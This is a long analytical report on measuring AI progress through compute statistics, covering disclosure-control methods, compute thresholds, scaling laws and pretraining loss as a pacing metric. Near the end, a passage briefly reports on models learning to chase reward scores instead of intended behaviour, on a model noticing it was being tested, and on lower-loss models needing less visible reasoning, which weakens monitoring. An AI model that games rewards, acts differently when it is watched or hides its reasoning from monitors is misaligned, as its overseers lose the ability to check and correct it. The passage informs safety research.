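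Studies of a single field can provide more detail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool. The scientists Anthropic surveyed, however, rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, so the most common use of AI in science may not be the most important one.

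### Which questions compute can answer

Compute data would be most useful for measuring how heavily businesses use AI, in combination with surveys that measure how many use it. Suppose an office traced inference to final users and found that health care's chip-hours had tripled between November 2025 and October 2026. Over that period, the share of health care businesses using AI rose about 1.5-fold. If the number of businesses stayed the same, chip-hours per business using AI must have roughly doubled, which neither source could show alone. The office could also publish how many organisations were behind each sector's total, so that readers could tell wide use from heavy use by a few.

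If use per business doubled, doctors might be having AI draft more of their notes, or the software company might have moved to a larger model. The increase wouldn't show whether the notes had improved, because a note that leaves out a patient's allergy takes about as many chip-hours as one that includes it. To find out how good AI is at medical notes, somebody has to compare the notes with the consultations. A bank's fraud detector and a biologist's protein model each need a different test.

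Chip-hours also don't show what an organisation gains from using AI. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Two hospitals could use the same amount of compute for medical notes, but only one might rearrange its clinics so that doctors saw more patients. Sector figures could still be useful for deciding where to look. If chip-hours for medical notes tripled in a year, a health regulator would have good reason to start checking a sample of the notes.

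## Can the figures be published without revealing whose they are?

Leaving out names may not hide the largest users, because a few developers use so much compute that people in the industry could guess which figures are theirs. For example, Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concluded that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words and almost certainly uses more Nvidia compute through the cloud than any other developer.

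Nvidia gave no amount, so readers learned who the company was but not how much compute it used. An aggregated report would print amounts without describing any company, but a reader who recognised the company behind an amount would learn something that the company had never published.

### When is a total safe to publish?

Statistical offices face the same problem whenever one steelworks makes most of a region's steel. They use disclosure control rules to decide which totals are safe to publish. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), defines the most common ones.

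The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If a total covered only two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. The British Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) cites a legal minimum of five for business surveys.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors doesn't help much if one company is far larger than the rest. Under a dominance rule, a total is unsafe to publish if the largest one or few contributors make up more than a set share of it. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service required at least three contributors, each with less than 60% of the total, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a chapter of a 2005 US government report.

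The p-percent rule instead considers what the second-largest contributor could work out about the largest. A total is unsafe if:

**total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest**

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, use 70, 20 and 10 million chip-hours, and the office wants to publish the total of 100 million. Birch can subtract its own 20 million and learn that Ash used at most 80 million. That is 14% above the true figure, so the total fails a 15-percent rule. The formula gives the same result, because subtracting Ash's and Birch's usage from the total leaves 10 million, which is less than 15% of Ash's usage (10.5 million).

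| Rule | Result for Ash, Birch and Cedar | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| At least three users | 3 users | Yes |
| At least five users | 3 users | No |
| Every user below 60% of the total | Ash has 70% | No |
| 10-percent rule | 10 left over, 7 needed | Yes |
| 15-percent rule | 10 left over, 10.5 needed | No |

*Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p-percent rule over dominance rules. If two companies used 50 and 49 out of a total of 100, neither would exceed a 90% limit, yet the smaller one could estimate the larger one's use to within 2%. A limit on the combined share of the two largest companies would block this total, but it also tends to block some safe ones.

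Offices usually don't disclose the percentage they use. *Methods for Tabular Data*, another chapter of the 2005 US report, explains why. Suppose readers know that an office leaves a margin of 20% around every total it withholds, and they work out from the rest of the table that a missing total lies between 80 and 120. They can then conclude that it is exactly 100.

These rules may be too weak for compute, because they usually assume that a company knows little about its rivals beyond what the office publishes. A cloud provider that rented chips to both Birch and Cedar could subtract their 30 from the total and learn Ash's use exactly. If Birch could estimate Cedar's use to within 50%, it could place Ash's between 65 and 75, which is within about 7% of the truth. The US chapter describes a stricter rule for this situation, which replaces p% in the formula with p ÷ q, where q is how closely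 rivals can already estimate one another's figures. With p at 10% and q at 50%, the total would be unsafe to publish, because it would need 14 left over instead of 7 and has only 10.

### Subtracting one table from another

A set of tables can reveal a company's figure even if each table is safe by itself. For example, one table might show that the five companies using more than 70 million chip-hours used 1,000 million in total, and another that the four using more than 100 million used 920 million. The difference, 80 million chip-hours, is the fifth company's use. A reader who knew which of the five companies used the least would know whose figure it was.

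Withholding a single row may not help either. Suppose a report gives a total of 566 million chip-hours, with 476 million for finance and 80 million for health care, and withholds the only other row, defence. Anyone can subtract and find that defence used 10 million. The office would have to withhold health care as well, so that readers could work out only the two rows' combined total of 90 million. Health researchers would then lose a figure that was safe to publish by itself.

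Quarterly reports let readers compare totals over time, which can reveal one developer's usage. If five large developers used 500 million chip-hours in spring, and six used 620 million in summer, the newcomer probably used about 120 million, unless the others' usage changed a lot. Readers would often know who the newcomer was, because companies tend to announce large chip rentals.

*Technical Notes* (1994), an appendix to an earlier edition of the US report, advises withholding the change between two periods if either period's figure was withheld. For monthly or quarterly series, it suggests using the previous year's data to choose which rows to withhold, and keeping to that choice after checking for new risks. That works better for farming than for AI, where a company's compute can quadruple in a year and make a previously safe row unsafe to publish.

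### Broader groups and later reports

The easiest remedy is to merge rows. If the office added ten small companies with 1 million chip-hours each to the row for Ash, Birch and Cedar, the total would be 110 million. Birch could then conclude only that Ash used at most 90 million, which is 29% too high, so the total would pass the 15-percent rule. But readers could no longer tell whether growth came from the largest developers or from everyone else, which is one of the main things an aggregated report could show. Merging also does little to hide Ash if everyone knows it dominates the row.

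Delaying publication makes the result of Birch's subtraction less useful, though no less accurate. If Ash's compute quadrupled every year, a figure published a year late would show about a quarter of its current use. That would be less helpful to a rival planning its next model, but a government hoping for early warning of faster progress would also get its warning a year late. A six-month delay might be a fair compromise for detailed tables, with a rough national total published sooner.

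### Adding noise

An office can also add random noise to its figures. For one online farm data tool, US agencies added noise to the underlying records before totaling them and kept the details of the noise secret. They also applied the p-percent rule.

Differential privacy is a way of adding noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Including or removing any one user may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The office chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. For a total, one standard method adds a random number, positive or negative, whose average size is:

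**average error = the most that one user can contribute ÷ ε**

Suppose the office assumes that no company in Ash's row uses more than 80 million chip-hours. At ε = 1, the average error would be 80 million. If the true total is 100 million, the published figure could easily be 20 million or 180 million. Now suppose 3,000 clinics use 60 million chip-hours in total, and none uses more than 0.1 million. At the same ε, the average error would be 0.1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the total.

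Repeated publication makes this worse, because readers could average the noise away over time. To keep ε at 1 for a year of quarterly reports, the office could use 0.25 each quarter, which would raise the average error in Ash's row to 320 million. Differential privacy could therefore protect thousands of clinics with almost no loss of accuracy, but it would make the row for frontier developers useless.

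Since everyone knows that the big developers exist, the office could make a weaker promise to hide only changes of up to 5 million chip-hours in any one company's use. The average error would then be 5 million at ε = 1. Rivals couldn't tell whether Ash had run one more medium-sized experiment, but Birch could still work out that Ash used at most about 80 million.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

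Secure computation lets companies calculate a total without showing anyone their individual figures. In one simple version, each company splits its figure into three random-looking pieces and sends one to each of three separate offices. The pieces add up to a number whose last three digits are the company's figure. For example, Ash's pieces below add up to 2,070, so its figure is 70.

| Company | Piece for office 1 | Piece for office 2 | Piece for office 3 |
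|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ash (70) | 412 | 905 | 753 |
| Birch (20) | 138 | 644 | 238 |
| Cedar (10) | 871 | 260 | 879 |
| **Last three digits of the sum** | **421** | **809** | **870** |

Each office publishes only its bottom number. The three numbers add up to 2,100, and the last three digits give the correct total, 100. The offices can learn a company's figure only if all three combine their pieces, so a spy who broke into one office would find nothing useful.

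This protects the records, but Birch can still subtract its 20 from the published total of 100. The offices would still need a disclosure rule, although they could test the total with further secure calculations before revealing it. They would also have trouble finding mistakes. If Cedar accidentally entered 100 instead of 10, the total would be 190 and nobody would see the wrong figure. Heim and colleagues list verifying information while preserving privacy as one of the problems researchers still need to solve.

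### What outsiders already know

None of these methods can hide what companies and journalists have already made public. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined these figures with data on Nvidia's sales to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million.

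Anthropic had disclosed less, but a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Reporters had also widely identified an Amazon campus in Indiana as built for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimated that it had roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips.

The rough size of the biggest developers is already fairly well known. Disclosure control would still offer some protection, because Epoch AI's range for OpenAI extends more than 25% in each direction, and a total that failed the 15-percent rule could let a rival narrow that range. The range also describes only capacity. Outsiders know much less about how many hours the chips run and what they run, so an official report could reveal the most about those.

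### Should the largest users be named?

If readers can guess the names anyway, an office might do better to publish them. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what developers could disclose before a large training run, including the expected compute and the cluster's location and size. Belfield argues that this would give governments and the public more warning. Evaluators could plan their tests, and schools and job centres could prepare for new systems. Outsiders could also check a company's claims about compute, training time, data and expected capability against one another, and question any inconsistencies.

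Publishing each developer's past compute use would give less warning than announcing future runs, but it would make the same kind of checking easier. It would also show whether an increase came from one developer or from the whole industry.

The main objection is that compute figures reveal trade secrets. If Ash's training compute suddenly doubled, rivals might guess that a new model was coming and release their own sooner. They could also combine Ash's customer compute with its revenue to estimate its cost per request. Belfield acknowledges that companies may consider information about costs, performance and release dates sensitive, and argues that governments should weigh the harm against the public benefit.

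Publishing the location of a training cluster could also help attackers choose a target, but an aggregated report doesn't need to include locations. Belfield argues that the largest clusters are becoming obvious anyway, since a one-gigawatt site would be too big to be a sensible choice for inference. That argument is less convincing now that developers spread training across several sites and use much more inference in training.

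Collusion is harder to rule out. Belfield argues that sharing information with the public or a government shouldn't raise competition concerns, unlike sharing it privately with selected rivals. But if only four or five developers matter, regular public figures could still help them keep a quiet agreement to spend less on research, because each could check whether the others were complying. A competition authority might treat this as a cartel, though people who want AI companies to slow down together would welcome it. Which view was right would depend on whether the companies had public permission to coordinate.

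For its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR reviewed data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, including that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration it found, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for them. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

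Anthropic's reason is partly about safety, since helping a less careful developer catch up could be dangerous, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. The redactions suggest that developers will accept public conclusions more readily than public evidence. They are weaker evidence about how developers would treat compute totals, which reveal far less about how to build a model than research results do. Anthropic had voluntarily published shares of its research compute less than two months earlier.

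Companies could also choose whether their figures may be revealed. European trade statisticians give special protection only to companies that ask for it, because the normal rules would hide much of the detail. US farm statisticians sometimes publish an unsafe total if every company at risk agrees. If Ash agreed to publication of the total of 100, the office would only need to protect Birch and Cedar. Ash could work out that Birch used at most 30, which is 50% above the true figure, so the total would pass.

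A company puts the others at more risk by publishing its own figure than by agreeing to the release of a total. If Ash announced that it had used 70, Birch could subtract that and its own 20 from the total to learn Cedar's exact use. An office that named only the companies that agreed to it might therefore expose the rest. It would be fairer to name every company above a certain size and publish only each one's total compute for the year. Splits by purpose are more sensitive and less known to outsiders, so they should be published only as group totals.

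### Full data for a regulator

Belfield suggests sharing limited information with the public and full details with trusted bodies such as a company's home government. The EU's data centre database already works roughly this way: officials see site records and everyone else sees totals. For compute, a regulator could see each developer's quarterly chip-hours by purpose, while the public would see only group totals that met the disclosure rules.

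The public would then have to trust the regulator's reading of the data, but outside experts could check some of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could therefore learn of informed outsiders' reservations without seeing all the evidence.

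The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers work with confidential records in secure rooms after swearing to protect the data, and its staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers could use similar rooms to test whether a jump in one row of the compute data came from real growth or from a change in how one company labelled its jobs. They could then publish the answer without revealing the company's figures.

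A harder choice is whether the office that collects the data should also enforce rules on AI companies. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis may share company records from its investment surveys with other agencies only for statistical purposes. The British guidance warns that respondents who don't trust an office to keep their data safe may supply poor information, and a developer that feared losing a licence would have a much stronger reason to do so. A purely statistical office would probably get more accurate figures. But if its records showed that a company had trained a far larger model than it had declared, the office might not be allowed to tell the regulator.

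## Does more training compute mean a more capable model?

Even if an office counted compute accurately and protected every company's secrets, its figures would help people follow AI progress only if compute tracked what models can do. When developers change only the scale of training, compute and capability are closely linked. But developers rarely change only the scale, and some of the largest recent improvements came from methods that added little training compute.

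### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its error on one token, called the loss, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Researchers average the loss over text outside the training data.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a team that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later co-founded Anthropic, showed that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers now often write the relationship as:

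**loss = floor + a ÷ compute^b**

The floor is the error that no model can remove, because even a perfect reader can't know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs. The figures below are invented and assume a floor of 1.7 and a *b* of 0.15. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the error above the floor.

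| Training compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁴ | 0.40 | 2.10 | 12% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.28 | 1.98 | 14% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.20 | 1.90 | 15% |

Developers fit curves of loss against compute to small training runs, then use them to forecast the loss of a very expensive model before they pay to train it. The forecast works only if the large run uses the same methods as the small runs and similar data.

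A small, steady fall in loss can have uneven effects on test scores. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, and at 98% it solves 67%. Someone who saw only the test scores would think the model had learned almost nothing for a long time and then improved suddenly. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall because a model has become better at predicting football reports, which may not help with mathematics.

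### Putting many tests on one scale

Any one test is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. They assumed an S-shaped relationship:

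**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units more capable scores 88%, and one four units more capable scores 98%, so the first two units add 38 percentage points and the next two add only 10. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI uses this method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

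The scale agrees fairly well with other evidence. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in results on average. It also closely followed a separate measure of AI progress based on how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. But one number can't describe every skill. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves interpreting images. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do so more aggressively. As with IQ points, a 10-point rise may not represent the same improvement at every level of the scale.

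### How much capability does compute buy?

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked at models that shared a training method and differed mainly in scale. They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Within each family, they fitted this formula:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

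On the same scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in its March 2023 version, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 at a high reasoning setting. At the average *k*, OpenAI would have needed roughly 500 times as much training compute to close that gap through scale alone. This estimate is very uncertain because *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so the factor could be anywhere from about 190 to 6,300. But OpenAI used less than 100 times as much, and it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which scored only 2.09. Better methods must therefore explain much of the improvement.

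Ho and colleagues left models trained by distillation out of their main analysis, because the compute used for the final training run may explain little of their capability. Their evidence is also weakest for closed models, especially recent ones, which matter most. Epoch AI notes that it has much less information about the training compute of these models than about that of open models.

### Should compute decide which models to examine?

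Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes compute as a first filter for general-purpose models, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would then test the selected models and decide what precautions they need. Even a crude filter can be useful. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 need careful testing. A threshold that selected 60 models, including 19 of those 20, would avoid 939 unnecessary reviews but miss one model that needed testing.

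Compute also has practical advantages. Epoch AI points out that developers roughly decide how much they will use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures can be compared across companies. Capability tests, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model to test.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against relying on compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to identify the right models. One of Hooker's examples was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from the year before. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a fifth as much as Falcon 180B, by the standard formula of six operations per parameter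 per token.

Hooker would prefer compute thresholds that change with the field and are used alongside other measures. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics. The two sides disagree mainly about whether compute distinguishes between models well enough to be used to decide which ones get examined at all.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

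机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports Kaplan's view that total training compute had become a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss, because rapid algorithmic progress in recent years had driven most of the growth in capabilities. Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single training run. But he said that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

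According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers, which is as much training as 50,000 H100s could provide. After the disclosure, Nesov reduced the estimate to about 25,000 H100s.

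The disclosure supports Hooker's objection to a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. A filter that misses frontier models fails at its main purpose, even if it catches the strongest ones. A lower threshold might work better as methods improve, and Anthropic has been asking for 10²⁵ since June 2026. But compute budgets are also growing, and Epoch AI had warned that regulators would face many qualifying models unless they raised their thresholds over time. Compute can probably still rule out very small general-purpose models, but it has become a poor way to choose among the large ones.

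### Why models with equal compute differ

**Better data** lets a model learn more from the same number of operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on the 2025 data needed about a twelfth of the compute to match those trained on the 2019 data. Improvements in model design reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7.

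The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later collections drew on far more of the web, and their makers trained software to select the pages most likely to improve a model. However, Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶. They suspect that strict selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. A large model might also have to train on a small, carefully chosen collection dozens of times, which tends to work less well than training on a larger, less selective one.

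Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little extra compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

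On Ho and colleagues' scale, the improvement was 0.51 units. With their average value of *k*, OpenAI would have needed about 20 times as much compute to achieve it through scale alone. A 10% increase in compute would have added less than 0.02 units. Some of the improvement came from o1 generating more reasoning before it answered, rather than from training.

Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it needs a starting model capable enough to succeed sometimes. Over 8,000 steps of this training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from solving about 10% of the problems in a mathematics competition to solving 71%. The training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Repeating these early gains may require more compute. In 2025, Epoch AI found that developers were increasing compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, so reasoning training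 might soon account for most training compute.

**Distillation** lets a small model (the student) benefit from compute that developers used on a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary training, a text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can also provide the probability it assigns to each alternative. If the text reads "the doctor prescribed antibiotics", the teacher might assign a probability of 30% to "antibiotics", 20% to "rest" and almost zero to "bananas". The student therefore learns more from each example.

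DistilBERT, an early success of this method, kept 97% of its teacher's performance but took only 3% as much compute to train. A student can also be a leading model. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of the best models of its time, from GPT-4.5.

**Using more compute to answer a question** can improve results without any further training. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, use a calculator or search the web, or try a problem several times. Suppose it solves a programming problem on 20% of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct program. Ten independent attempts would then give it an 89% chance of finding at least one solution. The benefit is much smaller when nobody can easily tell which answer is right, as with career advice.

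In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw this as a fundamental challenge to laws based on the scale of pre-training. Two customers can get quite different performance from the same model if one pays for more computing per answer or has better software around it. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model far better at programming by giving it access to outside tools and databases.

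### What a sum of operations hides

These differences matter more because some operations add considerably more to capability than others, as Epoch AI's article explains. The article also explains that the usual count of pre-training and post-training compute omits some of the compute that made the model capable, such as the teacher model's compute in distillation.

Reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, are another example. A developer may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. Researchers at OpenAI partly credited a good reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

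An aggregated report of all chip-hours would include much more of this compute than a count for one model, as the table shows.

| Source of improvement | In the model's own training compute? | In a complete total of chip-hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice of data | Hardly | Yes, as research |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, if the count includes post-training | Yes |
| Distillation | Usually only the student's training | Yes, including the teacher |
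| Reward models | Usually not | Yes |
| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | No | Yes, as inference |

The total would still give equal weight to operations of very different value. If a developer moved a tenth of its chips from pre-training to a new form of reasoning training, its models might improve greatly while its reported chip-hours stayed the same. Researchers don't yet know how to weight the different uses, partly because their effects depend on one another. For example, a reward model is useful only if the model it helps train is good enough to benefit.

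### Small models with one strong skill

Compute is an even worse guide to how capable specialised models are. Chess programs that run on a phone can beat every human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped two of its creators win a Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, over 30,000 times less than 10²⁶.

A specialised model doesn't have to learn unrelated subjects such as law, poetry and Portuguese. Its developers can also build knowledge of the problem into its design and train it on directly relevant data. A chess program gets perfect feedback from the rules of the game, and AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. In both cases, much of the effort went into something other than training compute.

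Heim and Koessler's argument is about general-purpose models, so AlphaFold 2 doesn't refute it. But a regulator worried about biological design tools would need another way to find them, or at least a much lower threshold, like the one the revoked US executive order set for biology.

### Measuring prediction instead of compute

If better data and methods make compute misleading, developers could measure the resulting loss instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training, and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity, which equals e^loss, expresses the same information as roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Pachocki argued that companies should follow progress in prediction itself, because most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes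 from learning to predict a very large body of data.

Pretraining loss reflects gains from data and model design that a count of operations misses. It doesn't saturate as quickly as an ordinary benchmark, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A record of training compute alone couldn't show how much of that acceleration came from better methods.

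Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks better even though they are equally good. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could quite easily prepare such a text.

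OpenAI's curve may also have faults. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the curve for this. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the recent acceleration, but can't rule it out.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures in response, but objected to using it as a limit for three reasons. The first is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reported them. The two companies used different data and units, so their losses can't be compared.

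| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A well-pretrained model can usually do at least some things well, and later training may reveal or add much more.

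Loss appears to track capability much more closely among recent models from one developer. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, including three that Anthropic had not released. Ranking them by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that one neighbouring pair is reversed. Loss may therefore work well for comparing models that have had similar later training.

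Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. Customers pay for a model's answers and never see its pretraining loss. A developer might change the settings near the end of pretraining, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token, without harming the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing one but could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to decide whether a less obvious change was honest research or an attempt to avoid the limit.

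Outsiders can check total compute more easily, because to check pretraining loss they need access to the developer's model.

The third objection is that a limit on loss could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. A mistake in how developers reward a model can teach it to aim for high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic compared four models that had the same later training and found the least misaligned behaviour in those with the strongest pretraining. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested.

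Stronger pre-training can also give people less to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replied that the models used as monitors would also improve. Neither company has shown which effect matters more, so the third objection is weaker than the first, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures support directly.

Kaplan would combine loss with a measure of finished models' capabilities, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and with tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up AI research.

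### Ranking models and following the field

Training compute reliably ranks two models only when their developers used similar methods and data. When the models come from different developers or years, even a large difference in compute can mislead. According to Ho and colleagues' formula, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability, but the change from GPT-4o to o1 added 0.51 with only a little more training. Someone choosing between two models, or deciding which one a regulator should examine first, would learn much more by testing them.

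Tracking a whole field is in some respects easier than tracking individual models. One developer's unusually good data and another's failed training run may partly cancel out, and a complete total includes the teacher models, reward models and experiments that counts for individual models leave out. Across the models that Ho and colleagues studied, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. But developers were also improving their methods while buying more chips, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to compute.

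The errors also don't cancel when the whole industry adopts a new method at once. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. It estimates growth of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and someone tracking only that figure would have had little warning of the change.

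Capability scores can give false alarms too. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Different measures of progress can also disagree. METR noted that OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall much faster in 2026, but improvement in capability scores had not sped up as much.

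Compute data would be most useful for interpreting changes in capability scores. If scores and research compute both rose sharply, a real acceleration in AI progress would be more plausible. If only the scores rose, researchers could look for a new training method, more compute used per answer, or a problem with the tests.

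## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations. Analysts therefore need to know how fast methods are improving to infer AI progress from total compute. Estimates range from about 1.6-fold to nearly 60-fold a year.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute combines this gain with the compute that developers actually use:

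**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year**

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and another with the same amount in 2026, when its methods are ten times as efficient. The 2026 model's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, because the developer would have needed that much to get the same result with its 2024 methods.

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, then:

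**compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ (yearly factor)^*t***

The table applies this to a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | After three years |
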